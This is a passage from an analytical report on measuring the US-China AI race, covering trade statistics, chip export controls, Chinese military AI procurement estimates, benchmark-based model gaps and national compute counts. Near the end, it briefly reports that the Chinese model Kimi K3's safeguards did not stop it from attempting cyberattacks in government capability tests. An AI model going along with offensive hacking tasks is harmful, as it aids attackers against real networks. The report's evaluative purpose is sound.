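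The Census Bureau also publishes total US goods trade in 2017 prices. By that measure, imports in July 2026 cost about a quarter more than the same goods in 2017, and exports cost about a third more. Seasonally adjusted trade with China was $35.9 billion in July, 32 percent below the 2017 monthly average of $53 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it was about $28 billion, 47 percent below that average. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies average prices for all US trade to trade with China. Those averages include oil and gold, and Chinese manufactured goods have probably risen less in price.

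Buying early to avoid a tariff shifts the timing of trade without changing its total value. If an importer brings in $1 million of lamps a month and learns in March that a tariff will start in July, it might bring in $2 million a month from April to June and none from July to September. Its trade would seem to double and then vanish, even though its customers bought the same number of lamps each month. IndustryWeek's *US Trade Deficit Contracts Slightly in September* (2026) attributes large swings in American trade since January 2025 to companies rushing to get ahead of tariffs.

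Ireland is an extreme case. The United States imported $95 billion of Irish goods in the first seven months of 2025 and only $35 billion in the same months of 2026, although relations between the two countries had not broken down. The effect is harder to see for China, possibly because the first new tariffs on Chinese goods came early in the year. US trade with China in the first quarter of 2025 was about the same as in an average quarter of 2024.

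Comparisons with early 2025 can mislead because most of the tariffs came later. From January to July 2026, US trade with China was 14 percent lower than a year earlier, but in the second quarter it was 10 percent higher. A writer could use the first figure to show that relations were getting worse, or the second to show that they were getting better. The second is the better guide to the recent direction because both quarters it compares came after the April 2025 tariffs.

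### The Chinese count

China's customs service reports much higher figures than the United States does. It recorded $61.7 billion of trade between the two countries in September 2026, 50% more than the American total of $41.1 billion.

Sources differ on whether Chinese exports to the United States rose or fell in the first nine months of 2026. According to 24 часа, they rose by 9.8 percent to $348 billion. American data show imports from China of about $215 billion, more than a tenth lower than the year before.

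Shipping costs can't explain this, because freight and insurance add only about 7 percent to the value of American imports from China, and neither country normally includes them when it counts these goods. Tariffs are a more likely cause. An American importer pays less duty if it understates the value of Chinese goods or hides their origin, while a Chinese exporter has no such reason to understate their value to its own customs service. Small parcels may also contribute, because the Census Bureau estimates the value of imports worth $2,000 or less from past patterns, which may no longer hold.

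Hong Kong explains part of the gap in the other direction. The United States records goods shipped there as exports to Hong Kong, even if a buyer in mainland China receives them. Those exports rose from $21 billion in the first seven months of 2025 to $34 billion in the same months of 2026, while recorded exports to China stayed at $65 billion. Some of the increase could be gold, since American gold exports to all countries more than doubled.

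CSET sensibly used American data, since a forecasting question needs a single source. But if higher tariffs cause more understatement, the American figures will exaggerate both the fall in trade when tension rises and the recovery if tariffs come down. Analysts should be most confident when both countries' figures move in the same direction, which they have not done in 2026.

### Chips, chipmaking equipment and rare earths

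The main weakness of total trade as an indicator is that most of it has nothing to do with AI, and a narrower series might avoid this. In December 2020, CSET published four scenarios for how far the American and Chinese chip industries would separate. China could make more of its own chips, but only with equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Without that equipment, it would still need foreign chips, so a country that controlled the supply of both chips and equipment could restrict China's access to computing power now and its ability to replace foreign chips later.

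Foretell asked four related questions, listed in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020). Two covered American exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and two covered Chinese imports of each from all countries. Asking about both was useful because comparing them helps show the effect of American export controls. If American equipment sales fell while China's total imports held steady, other suppliers would have replaced American ones, and the controls would have hurt American companies more than China. If both fell, either America's allies had joined the controls or China had learned to do without foreign equipment.

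Trade data can't show whether American exports to China fell because export controls worked or because China became less dependent on American technology, and these explanations have opposite implications for the AI competition. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that broad American controls greatly accelerated China's efforts to stop using American chipmaking tools. On that view, exports can fall at first because the controls work and later because China has replaced the American tools. A rise in exports is also ambiguous, because Chinese companies that expect new controls have good reason to stockpile.

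The definitions also make the figure less useful for tracking AI chips. Foretell defined chips as everything under customs code 8542, which covers all integrated circuits. That includes cheap chips for washing machines but usually excludes AI processors already mounted on a circuit board or in a server, which fall under a code for computers. American exports to China also leave out chips that an American company designs, has made in Taiwan and ships directly to a Chinese customer. Many of the most important AI chips are made this way, so the figure could miss the sales that matter most.

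These data were also slow to arrive. The RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved its question on China's 2021 equipment imports on December 21, 2022, nearly a year after the period ended and more than two months after the United States had imposed its controls. Total trade figures for 2021 were available in early February 2022. For a warning indicator, the longer delay may outweigh the equipment data's better fit with AI.

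Foretell also tried China's share of revenue at five leading equipment makers (ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron) as a measure. Company accounts record a sale to a Chinese customer wherever the machine was built, so they avoid some of the problems with customs codes and shipping routes. However, the companies' financial years don't line up, and Foretell expected to have KLA's figures for only half of 2021 when it settled the question. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* uses revenue and market share in a similar way, and says the debate over controls too often proceeds without such data.

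Dollar value can be the wrong unit for measuring trade in goods such as rare earths. These metals go into magnets for motors, drones and missiles, and China dominates their processing. In 2025 it restricted exports of several of them in response to American tariffs. American imports of rare-earth metals and compounds are worth well under $1 billion a year, so a complete cutoff would reduce US-China trade by less than a quarter of one percent but could stop production lines. The number of export licenses China grants, or the tonnage it ships, would be a much better measure of Chinese pressure.

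Trade in advanced technology products is probably the most useful monthly series to track alongside total trade. China supplied 7.1 percent of American imports of these products in the first seven months of 2025 and 3.9 percent in the same months of 2026. American exports of them to China barely changed, at about $26 billion. The category is broad, and China's share fell partly because computer imports from Taiwan and Mexico surged. But Chinese sales of these products to the United States also fell by 31 percent in dollars, more than twice as fast as total trade, which suggests that the two countries are separating faster in technology than elsewhere.

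Foretell's successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, eventually moved away from trade values. In a later set of questions, it asked about China's progress in lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. These questions concern what China can build, which customs records don't measure. The initiative planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's own analysts.

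## Chinese military spending and purchasing on AI

Judging which country is trying harder, or whether the two are reacting to each other, requires Chinese spending figures as well as American ones. China's published defense budget has no line for AI, so researchers work from the budget total, government research programs, and notices in which the Chinese armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and their suppliers announce what they want to buy and whom they have hired. The usual estimates put Chinese military AI spending around 2020 in the low billions of dollars a year. The AI contracts with published prices in the main study of that year totaled only $49 million over eight months, so any such estimate rests mostly on assumptions.

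### The official total

China set its 2025 defense budget at 1.78 trillion yuan ($245.2 billion), according to The Star's *The AI race*. The budget was $154 billion in 2017, so it grew by about 6 percent a year in dollars, without adjusting for inflation. That is well below the 10 percent real growth that Wallace associated with an arms race.

China's published military budget omits several major categories of spending, according to the Pentagon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Chinese military spending in 2020 at $252 billion, more than the official 2021 budget of $209 billion. The last year with a detailed breakdown is 2017, when 41 percent went to equipment, according to *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study of Chinese military AI contracts (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021).

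### Estimating research from an unexplained remainder

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) provisionally estimated for CSET how much the Chinese government spent on AI research in 2018. For the military part, they started with the Ministry of Finance's total for science and technology and looked at the money the ministry had not assigned to a named purpose.

| Step | Amount | Basis |
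| --- | --- | --- |
| Government spending on science and technology | 832.7 billion yuan | Ministry of Finance |
| Part with a named purpose | 523.9 billion yuan | Ministry of Finance |
| Unexplained remainder | 308.8 billion yuan | Assumed to be military |
| Research share of the remainder, about 60 percent | 185 billion yuan | An academic study of 2011 spending |
| AI share of that research, 1 to 10 percent | 1.8 to 19 billion yuan ($0.3 to $2.7 billion) | Civilian research programs |

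The range comes entirely from uncertainty about the AI share, which is estimated from civilian programs because nobody outside the Chinese government has the military figure. AI made up 1 to 3 percent of basic research grants from China's main science foundation. For applied research, Acharya and Arnold read the descriptions of 594 projects in government funding calls. They found 22 that mentioned AI, intelligent systems or AI methods such as neural networks, and 85 when they also counted "smart" systems, autonomy and robotics. Many of the additional projects were for uses such as smart factories, where most of the money might go to machinery.

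Including civilian research, the estimate was $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had "very low certainty" in the military part and asked readers to take only rough orders of magnitude from their figures. Even the low end could be too high, because it assumes that the entire remainder was military, which they considered highly unlikely. If half of it was, the military range falls to between $0.13 billion and $1.3 billion.

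The estimate is more useful for ruling out very high figures. In 2018, US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson said that Chinese spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She gave no method and didn't say that she meant government research, but commentators compared the figure with the Pentagon's AI research budget of about $4 billion. Jamieson's figure is higher than the $63.3 billion that the Chinese finance ministry itemized for research in all fields in 2018.

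### From $49 million to $1.6 billion

Fedasiuk and colleagues began with purchases instead. They collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced contract awards, and 18,354 of the awards were public. A search for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", found 523 contracts. The researchers removed 180 that had little to do with AI, since "learning", for example, also matched contracts for military education. That left 343, of which 205 gave a price. The prices ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform that manages drone data, with an average of about $240,000. (An endnote gives the combined value as 3.5 billion yuan, but $49 million was about a tenth of that.)

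To get from these contracts to a national total, they multiplied AI's share of the notices by an estimate of the PLA's whole equipment budget:

343 ÷ 18,354 = 1.9 percent

1.9 percent × $86 billion = $1.6 billion

The $86 billion is 41 percent of the official 2021 budget, on the assumption that equipment's share had not changed since 2017.

Fedasiuk and colleagues call their $1.6 billion estimate a minimum, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much AI money goes to research rather than finished products. But the calculation assumes that AI's share of contracts equals its share of spending. A $1,300 alarm counts as one contract, just as a warship would. AI contracts are probably smaller than the average equipment contract, since the same budget pays for ships and missiles. If so, AI's share of spending is below 1.9 percent, and the estimate could be too high.

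The estimate also depends on which buyers' contracts are in the sample. The PLA's service branches awarded 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. State-owned companies, which buy everything from ball bearings to finished drones, awarded most of the rest. Among the service branches' contracts, about 5 percent involved AI. Using that share instead of 1.9 percent would raise the estimate to $4.3 billion.

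### How much is secret?

Another way to scale up is to start with the visible money and assume that some share of purchases is hidden:

total = visible purchases ÷ (1 − hidden share)

If the 2020 contracts without prices cost as much on average as the others, all 343 were worth about $82 million, or $123 million at a yearly rate. A total of $1.6 billion then implies that about 92 percent of the spending was hidden.

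A second starting point is a later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which analyzed 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices with prices totaled $535.5 million. Filling in the missing prices in the same way gives about $370 million a year. McFaul and colleagues did not scale their figure up to a total, and warned that their sample may not represent everything the PLA buys.

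| Assumed hidden share | Yearly total from 2020 notices | Yearly total from 2023-24 notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.12 billion | $0.37 billion |
| 50% | $0.25 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 75% | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 90% | $1.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 95% | $2.5 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 99% | $12 billion | $37 billion |

Raising the assumed hidden share of spending from 90 to 99 percent increases the estimated total tenfold. The last row is implausible for 2023-24, because $37 billion would be more than a third of the equipment budget if equipment still took 41 percent of the defense budget. The data can't narrow the range much further. In the 2020 sample, about one in eight award notices carried a secrecy label, compared with more than half of the notices that described what the PLA needed. The largest programs may not appear in such a collection.

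The two columns don't show that spending tripled, because the later study counted more broadly. It used a much longer list of search terms and a language model to help sort the results, and it included virtual reality, data collection and hardware that could support AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the commercial data company Datenna, used a narrower definition. It searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent" and flagged 1,617. That is under 0.2 percent, a tenth of the share in *Harnessed Lightning*, although Datenna's records may cover more than equipment.

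### Why dollar comparisons mislead

Exchange rates alone can change dollar estimates of China's spending. At the rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar that Acharya and Arnold used, China's 2025 defense budget would be $258 billion instead of $245 billion.

Price differences matter more. In 2020, roughly four yuan bought in China what a dollar bought in the United States, so a yuan went about 1.7 times as far as the exchange rate implied. (*Harnessed Lightning* says the yuan had more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar, apparently by misreading this figure.) The four-yuan rate is an average across the whole economy, and military AI is not a typical purchase. Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends 5 million yuan on engineers and 2 million on imported chips. At an exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar, the project costs $1 million. If the engineers' wages are converted at four yuan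 to the dollar and the chips at seven, an equivalent American project would cost about $1.5 million. If the laboratory spent all 7 million yuan on chips, the American equivalent would also cost $1 million.

State ownership makes prices harder to interpret. When the PLA buys from a state-owned company, one part of the state is paying another, and the price need not match the cost. It may be below cost if the state has already paid for the laboratory and its staff, or well above it if the company faces little competition. State-owned companies received an average of $747,340 per AI contract in 2023 and 2024, more than four times what other companies received, though they may have done bigger jobs. Many of the private suppliers in the 2020 study had also received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state, directly or indirectly.

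A lot of the money that helps China's military develop AI never passes through the defense budget. According to *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams 2025), local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, and the central government announced a $138 billion technology investment fund in March 2025. If a city pays for a university's computing center and the university uses it to design drone swarms for the PLA, the PLA's contract may cover only the researchers' time.

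Counting the whole fund as military spending would be a bigger mistake than leaving it out. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, found it unclear how much of China's planned AI spending was taking place. Acharya and Arnold took the example of 48 state-backed investment funds that might invest in AI. The funds' targets added up to $628 billion, but such funds had typically raised no more than a third of their targets, which would be $209 billion. If the funds invested a fifth of that in a year, which would be unusually fast, they would spend about $40 billion across all technologies. Under generous assumptions about AI's share, between $2 billion and $8 billion of that would go to AI. Most of this money is investment in businesses, so it is more comparable to American venture capital than to the Pentagon's budget.

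CSET described the PLA's investment in AI in 2020 as roughly equal to the American military's. It compared $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for China with $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for American AI, plus another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for American unmanned and autonomous systems. Since the Chinese count included autonomy, the American total should too, which makes it $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, less any overlap. The low end of the Chinese range is also an estimate of equipment purchases, while the high end is the upper limit for research spending in 2018. The evidence better supports the claim that the two countries' spending was within a factor of a few than the claim that it was equal.

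Chinese award notices should be compared with American contracts rather than with the Pentagon's much larger budget requests. Brookings counted about $2.9 billion a year in federal obligations under contracts that mention AI, nearly eight times the visible Chinese figure. The gap is certainly due in part to greater American openness, though greater American effort may also contribute.

### What the PLA buys, and from whom

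The notices are much better at showing what the PLA wants than how much it spends. In 2020, 35 percent of the AI contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, 18 percent were for intelligence and surveillance, and 11 percent were for maintenance and logistics. The PLA's ground force ordered $900,000 worth of "drone swarm targets", and its naval submarine academy bought signal processing that filters out interference.

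*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA describes what it wants before choosing a supplier. The PLA asked for software to help commanders make decisions, tools to create and detect deepfakes, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. It also made many requests for ways to find American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. Budget totals can't show this interest in American forces, which bears more directly on US-China relations than a general rise in spending would.

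Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting. It could also mean that the PLA buys its major systems through channels that aren't public.

According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), two US House committees reported in November 2026 that procurement records showed the PLA seeking servers to run the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The records show that the PLA wanted the servers, but not whether they arrived or whether officers relied on them. The committees also listed AI for writing medical records, which McFaul and colleagues would have left out because they excluded medical systems.

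Award notices also name the winners. Chin's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* traces 14 public defense contracts for AI-related systems that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won in 2023 and 2024, including work on tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organizations that won at least two AI contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that did not report any state ownership, and these companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But state-owned companies received about 63 percent of the money, counting only contracts with prices. Whether private or state-owned companies appear to lead China's military AI therefore depends on whether one compares the number of contracts or their value.

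The private share may be too high, because the study relied on what companies disclose about themselves. The top private supplier it identified, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. The new owners included iFlytek executives. The United States had restricted exports to iFlytek in 2019.

Supplier names are useful for export controls even when total spending is unknown. Only 8 percent of the 273 suppliers in the 2020 study appeared on American export control or sanctions lists, and one supplier of translation software relied on chips from the American company Nvidia.

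### Can the number of notices show a trend?

The notices are worth taking seriously. Fedasiuk and colleagues argue that a contract is a strong signal of intent, because an army with limited money buys only what it considers useful. The PLA also has a reason to make the notices specific, since it wants bids from companies that have never worked with it. Researchers can check some awards against the winners' press releases and product pages.

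McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, the last two years of data. That is an increase of 20 percent, though they give it as 16 percent. The recorded value rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchasing.

The data do not support so strong a conclusion. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that a set of notices from January to April 2023 is missing, so the comparison leaves out the first four months of both years. The notices they have from those months are worth $189.5 million, more than a third of the two-year total. Because the sums are so uneven, a few contracts could account for a 12.5 percent change.

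The PLA can also appear to be buying more AI when it is only publishing a larger share of its contract awards. Suppose it buys 1,000 AI products in each of two years but publishes 30 percent of the awards in the first year and 40 percent in the second. The count of published awards rises from 300 to 400. China has been trying for years to open military purchasing to private companies, and more open bidding would raise the share of awards that is published.

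A company that performs well on a public contract may get follow-on work through invitation-only or single-supplier contracts that the PLA doesn't publish. In the public record, the project would then seem to end just as the PLA began spending heavily on it.

Corruption inquiries also make the number of PLA purchasing notices harder to interpret. A 2023 investigation into equipment purchases going back to 2017 led to purges of senior officers and defense executives. In August 2026 the PLA asked the public to report suspected violations in purchasing by the Rocket Force, which controls China's missiles, according to The Straits Times' *China renews scrutiny of military procurement with call for tips*. Nervous officials might delay purchases, which would reduce the number of notices, or advertise contracts they would once have awarded privately, which would increase it.

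A new kind of request or a new supplier is therefore better evidence than a rise or fall in the count, if someone has kept a copy. CSET posted its 2020 award data on GitHub, where others can check them. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and their report does not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive.

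## The gap between American and Chinese models, and the chips behind them

Contracts and budget requests show what a government will pay for AI, but not what it gets for the money. For that, analysts compare the two countries' models and count the chips that run them. In autumn 2026, the best Chinese model trailed its American rival by 3 percent in one comparison and 28 percent in another.

### Points, months and cost

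The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between two models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. But if both models can solve nearly all the problems, their scores don't show which would do better on harder work.

Analysts often give the gap in months instead, by finding when American models reached the best Chinese model's current level. Companies release models at intervals and scores rarely match exactly, so analysts have to choose how to date that point. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best American model scored 100 in January, 110 in May and 120 in September, and that a Chinese model scores 113 in December. Counting from the American model just below it gives a lag of seven months, and counting from the one just above gives three. A line through the American scores passes 113 in early June, for a lag of about six months. The blogger scaling01 recommends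 using the line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A lag in months can stay the same while the difference in ability grows, if progress speeds up. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared. The rate for models without this ability was 6 points a year. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

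The third measure is the cost of doing the same work with models of similar ability. It matters most to customers who don't need the best model.

### The same two models, close together and far apart

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) compared it with several American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

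| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
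| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The two models look equal on mathematics because the tests have become too easy to separate them, but DeepSeek looks far behind on PortBench. Even the six-point gap on the science questions means that DeepSeek made two and a half times as many mistakes.

PortBench is also private, so companies can't prepare for it. Many AI companies buy training data aimed at benchmarks where they trail, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article about a later Chinese model. The practice is common in both countries, and it makes scores on well-known tests less informative about how models perform on other work.

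To combine the results, CAISI used a method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then put the abilities on an Elo scale, like the one for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of

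10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) = 14

On a task that DeepSeek had a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have had about a 93 percent chance.

CAISI put the lag at about eight months, because DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released the previous August. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated the lag at three to six months, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

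To compare costs, CAISI needed an American model similar to DeepSeek V4 in ability and price, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more. The range is wide partly because the companies charge different rates for reading and writing text. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $3.48 per million written, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50. If both models read a million tokens and wrote 100,000, DeepSeek would cost 74 percent more. If they read 100,000 and wrote a million, it would cost 20 percent less. Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same task, so comparing their costs requires testing them as well as checking their prices.

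CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick those that favored American models. But it gave hacking the same weight as mathematics, and a different weighting would change the estimated lag. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which enforces American chip controls, so estimates from outside the government are a useful check.

### Estimates of the lag since 2025

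Several organizations have published such estimates. Recorded Future, a commercial intelligence company, based its figure in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) on public Elo scores and the views of industry experts. CAISI (2026) found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but did not convert this result into a gap in months. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking and related skills.

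| Period or date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Chinese and American models | 3 to 6 months |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
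| After August 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Recorded Future thought the lag was shortening, but the later estimates show no clear trend and measure different things. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the best ones are mostly Chinese. But some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, so the four-month figure is not a comparison between countries.

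That figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's other work. It corresponds to a gap of 8 index points, which is seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Either the best models improved faster than that in 2026 or the two calculations define the lag differently.

None of these estimates is accurate to the month. Epoch AI scored the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6, with an uncertainty range of 141.0 to 147.2. At 14 points a year, that range spans about five months.

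Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). The 2025 edition took its figure from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the new figure also comes from Arena, the percentage means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Top scores are around 1,500, so 2.7 percent would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing how often voters prefer either model. The index also counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, but those counts reflect the size of each industry more than the quality of its best models.

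Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how far general rankings can differ from specialized tests. It ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the release, British and American government testers published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

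The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal choosing between the publicly available versions, the gap would therefore be smaller than these scores suggest.

Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by September on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models. A rank shows only how many models score higher, so a model can drop six places even if its score is close to the leaders'.

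The two autumn figures at the start of this section come from different tests. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. By late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up, so part of the apparent change since summer comes from the new tests. Tom's Hardware also treats the six-to-seven-month gap that Barry found in hacking as a gap in general ability.

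### Counting computing power by country

Training and running these models takes many specialized chips. The size of the American lead in computing power depends heavily on what the analyst counts.

| Measure | United States | China | China as a share of the US figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 4,670 terawatt-hours | 10,707 terawatt-hours | 229% |
| Data center capacity | 53.7 gigawatts | 31.9 gigawatts | 59% |
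| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% of world total | About 14% |

The first two rows come from JPMorganChase and the last from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Electricity is the weakest of the three indicators of AI capability. Industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, and Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power cannot make up for a lack of chips. Data center capacity includes buildings that do no AI work, and JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle.

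Counting chips is better, but different chips do different amounts of work. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, using the speed of Nvidia's H100 processor as the unit. Epoch AI says the conversion uses each chip's maximum speed at a simple type of arithmetic and ignores differences in memory and software. It is more accurate for training models than for running them.

There are two main ways to assign chips to countries, by where the chips end up or by which companies own them, and they can give different answers for the same chips. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, shown in the table, uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips end up. Its other database uses chip sales to assign chips to their owners. In that database, "China" means chips that Epoch AI infers were sold to Chinese companies, mainly Huawei's chips and the weaker versions that Nvidia and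 AMD designed to comply with American export controls.

| Chips used by a Chinese company | By location | By owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own chips, in China | China | China |
| Its own chips, in Malaysia | Malaysia | China |
| Chips rented from an American company, in Malaysia | Malaysia | United States |

China's share in the ownership database also depends on the unit. It is about 11 percent in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Huawei's systems use more electricity for the same work than the best American ones, so a share in gigawatts will tend to overstate China's share of computing power.

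### Smuggled, rented and hidden chips

The ownership database leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, implying a total of about 2 million. The world had more than 15 million at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Smuggling could therefore change China's share of the world total, though these figures are rough.

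| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | China's share of 15 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3 million | 9% |
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 11% |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 13% |
| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 19% |

Even the highest estimate leaves China far behind the United States, but it would more than double China's share.

Customs records can reveal some smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But such mismatches can have innocent causes, and this method can't detect chips that neither country records.

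Rented chips are harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that American rules did not cap how much computing power a Chinese customer could rent through the cloud, and that providers did not publish how much they rented out. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware reports that data centers elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity and that the developer of the GLM models has allegedly delayed releases. If both claims are right, Chinese companies had been renting a significant amount of computing power that neither way of counting chips had counted as China's.

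Some large sites are visible from space. Epoch AI used satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the computing power at the largest American site, and equal to about 4 percent of China's estimated total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will hold 141,000 by early 2028. Chips spread among ordinary buildings would be much harder to find. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* had to rely on a leaked transcript to study DeepSeek's computing resources, checking it against public documents and supply-chain data.

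### How much computing power a model needs

Chip totals don't show how much computing power went into a particular model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about 18 times the 3.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.1. It labels the DeepSeek estimate "confident" and the GPT-5 estimate "speculative", presumably because DeepSeek publishes much more about its models.

Estimates of the computing power used to train American models may be consistently too high. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that this has typically been true of outside estimates for Claude models. Outsiders can't easily check his claim, since Epoch AI lists no figure for most of the Claude models released in 2025. Averaging many estimates would not correct such an error, because they would all tend to be too high.

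If Kaplan is right, and the same is true of other American companies, analysts have probably overestimated how many chips a Chinese company would need to match American models. More of the American lead would then come from better methods, which rivals can learn without importing anything. More chips would still help, since companies also need them to run experiments and serve customers.

### What the model gap leaves out

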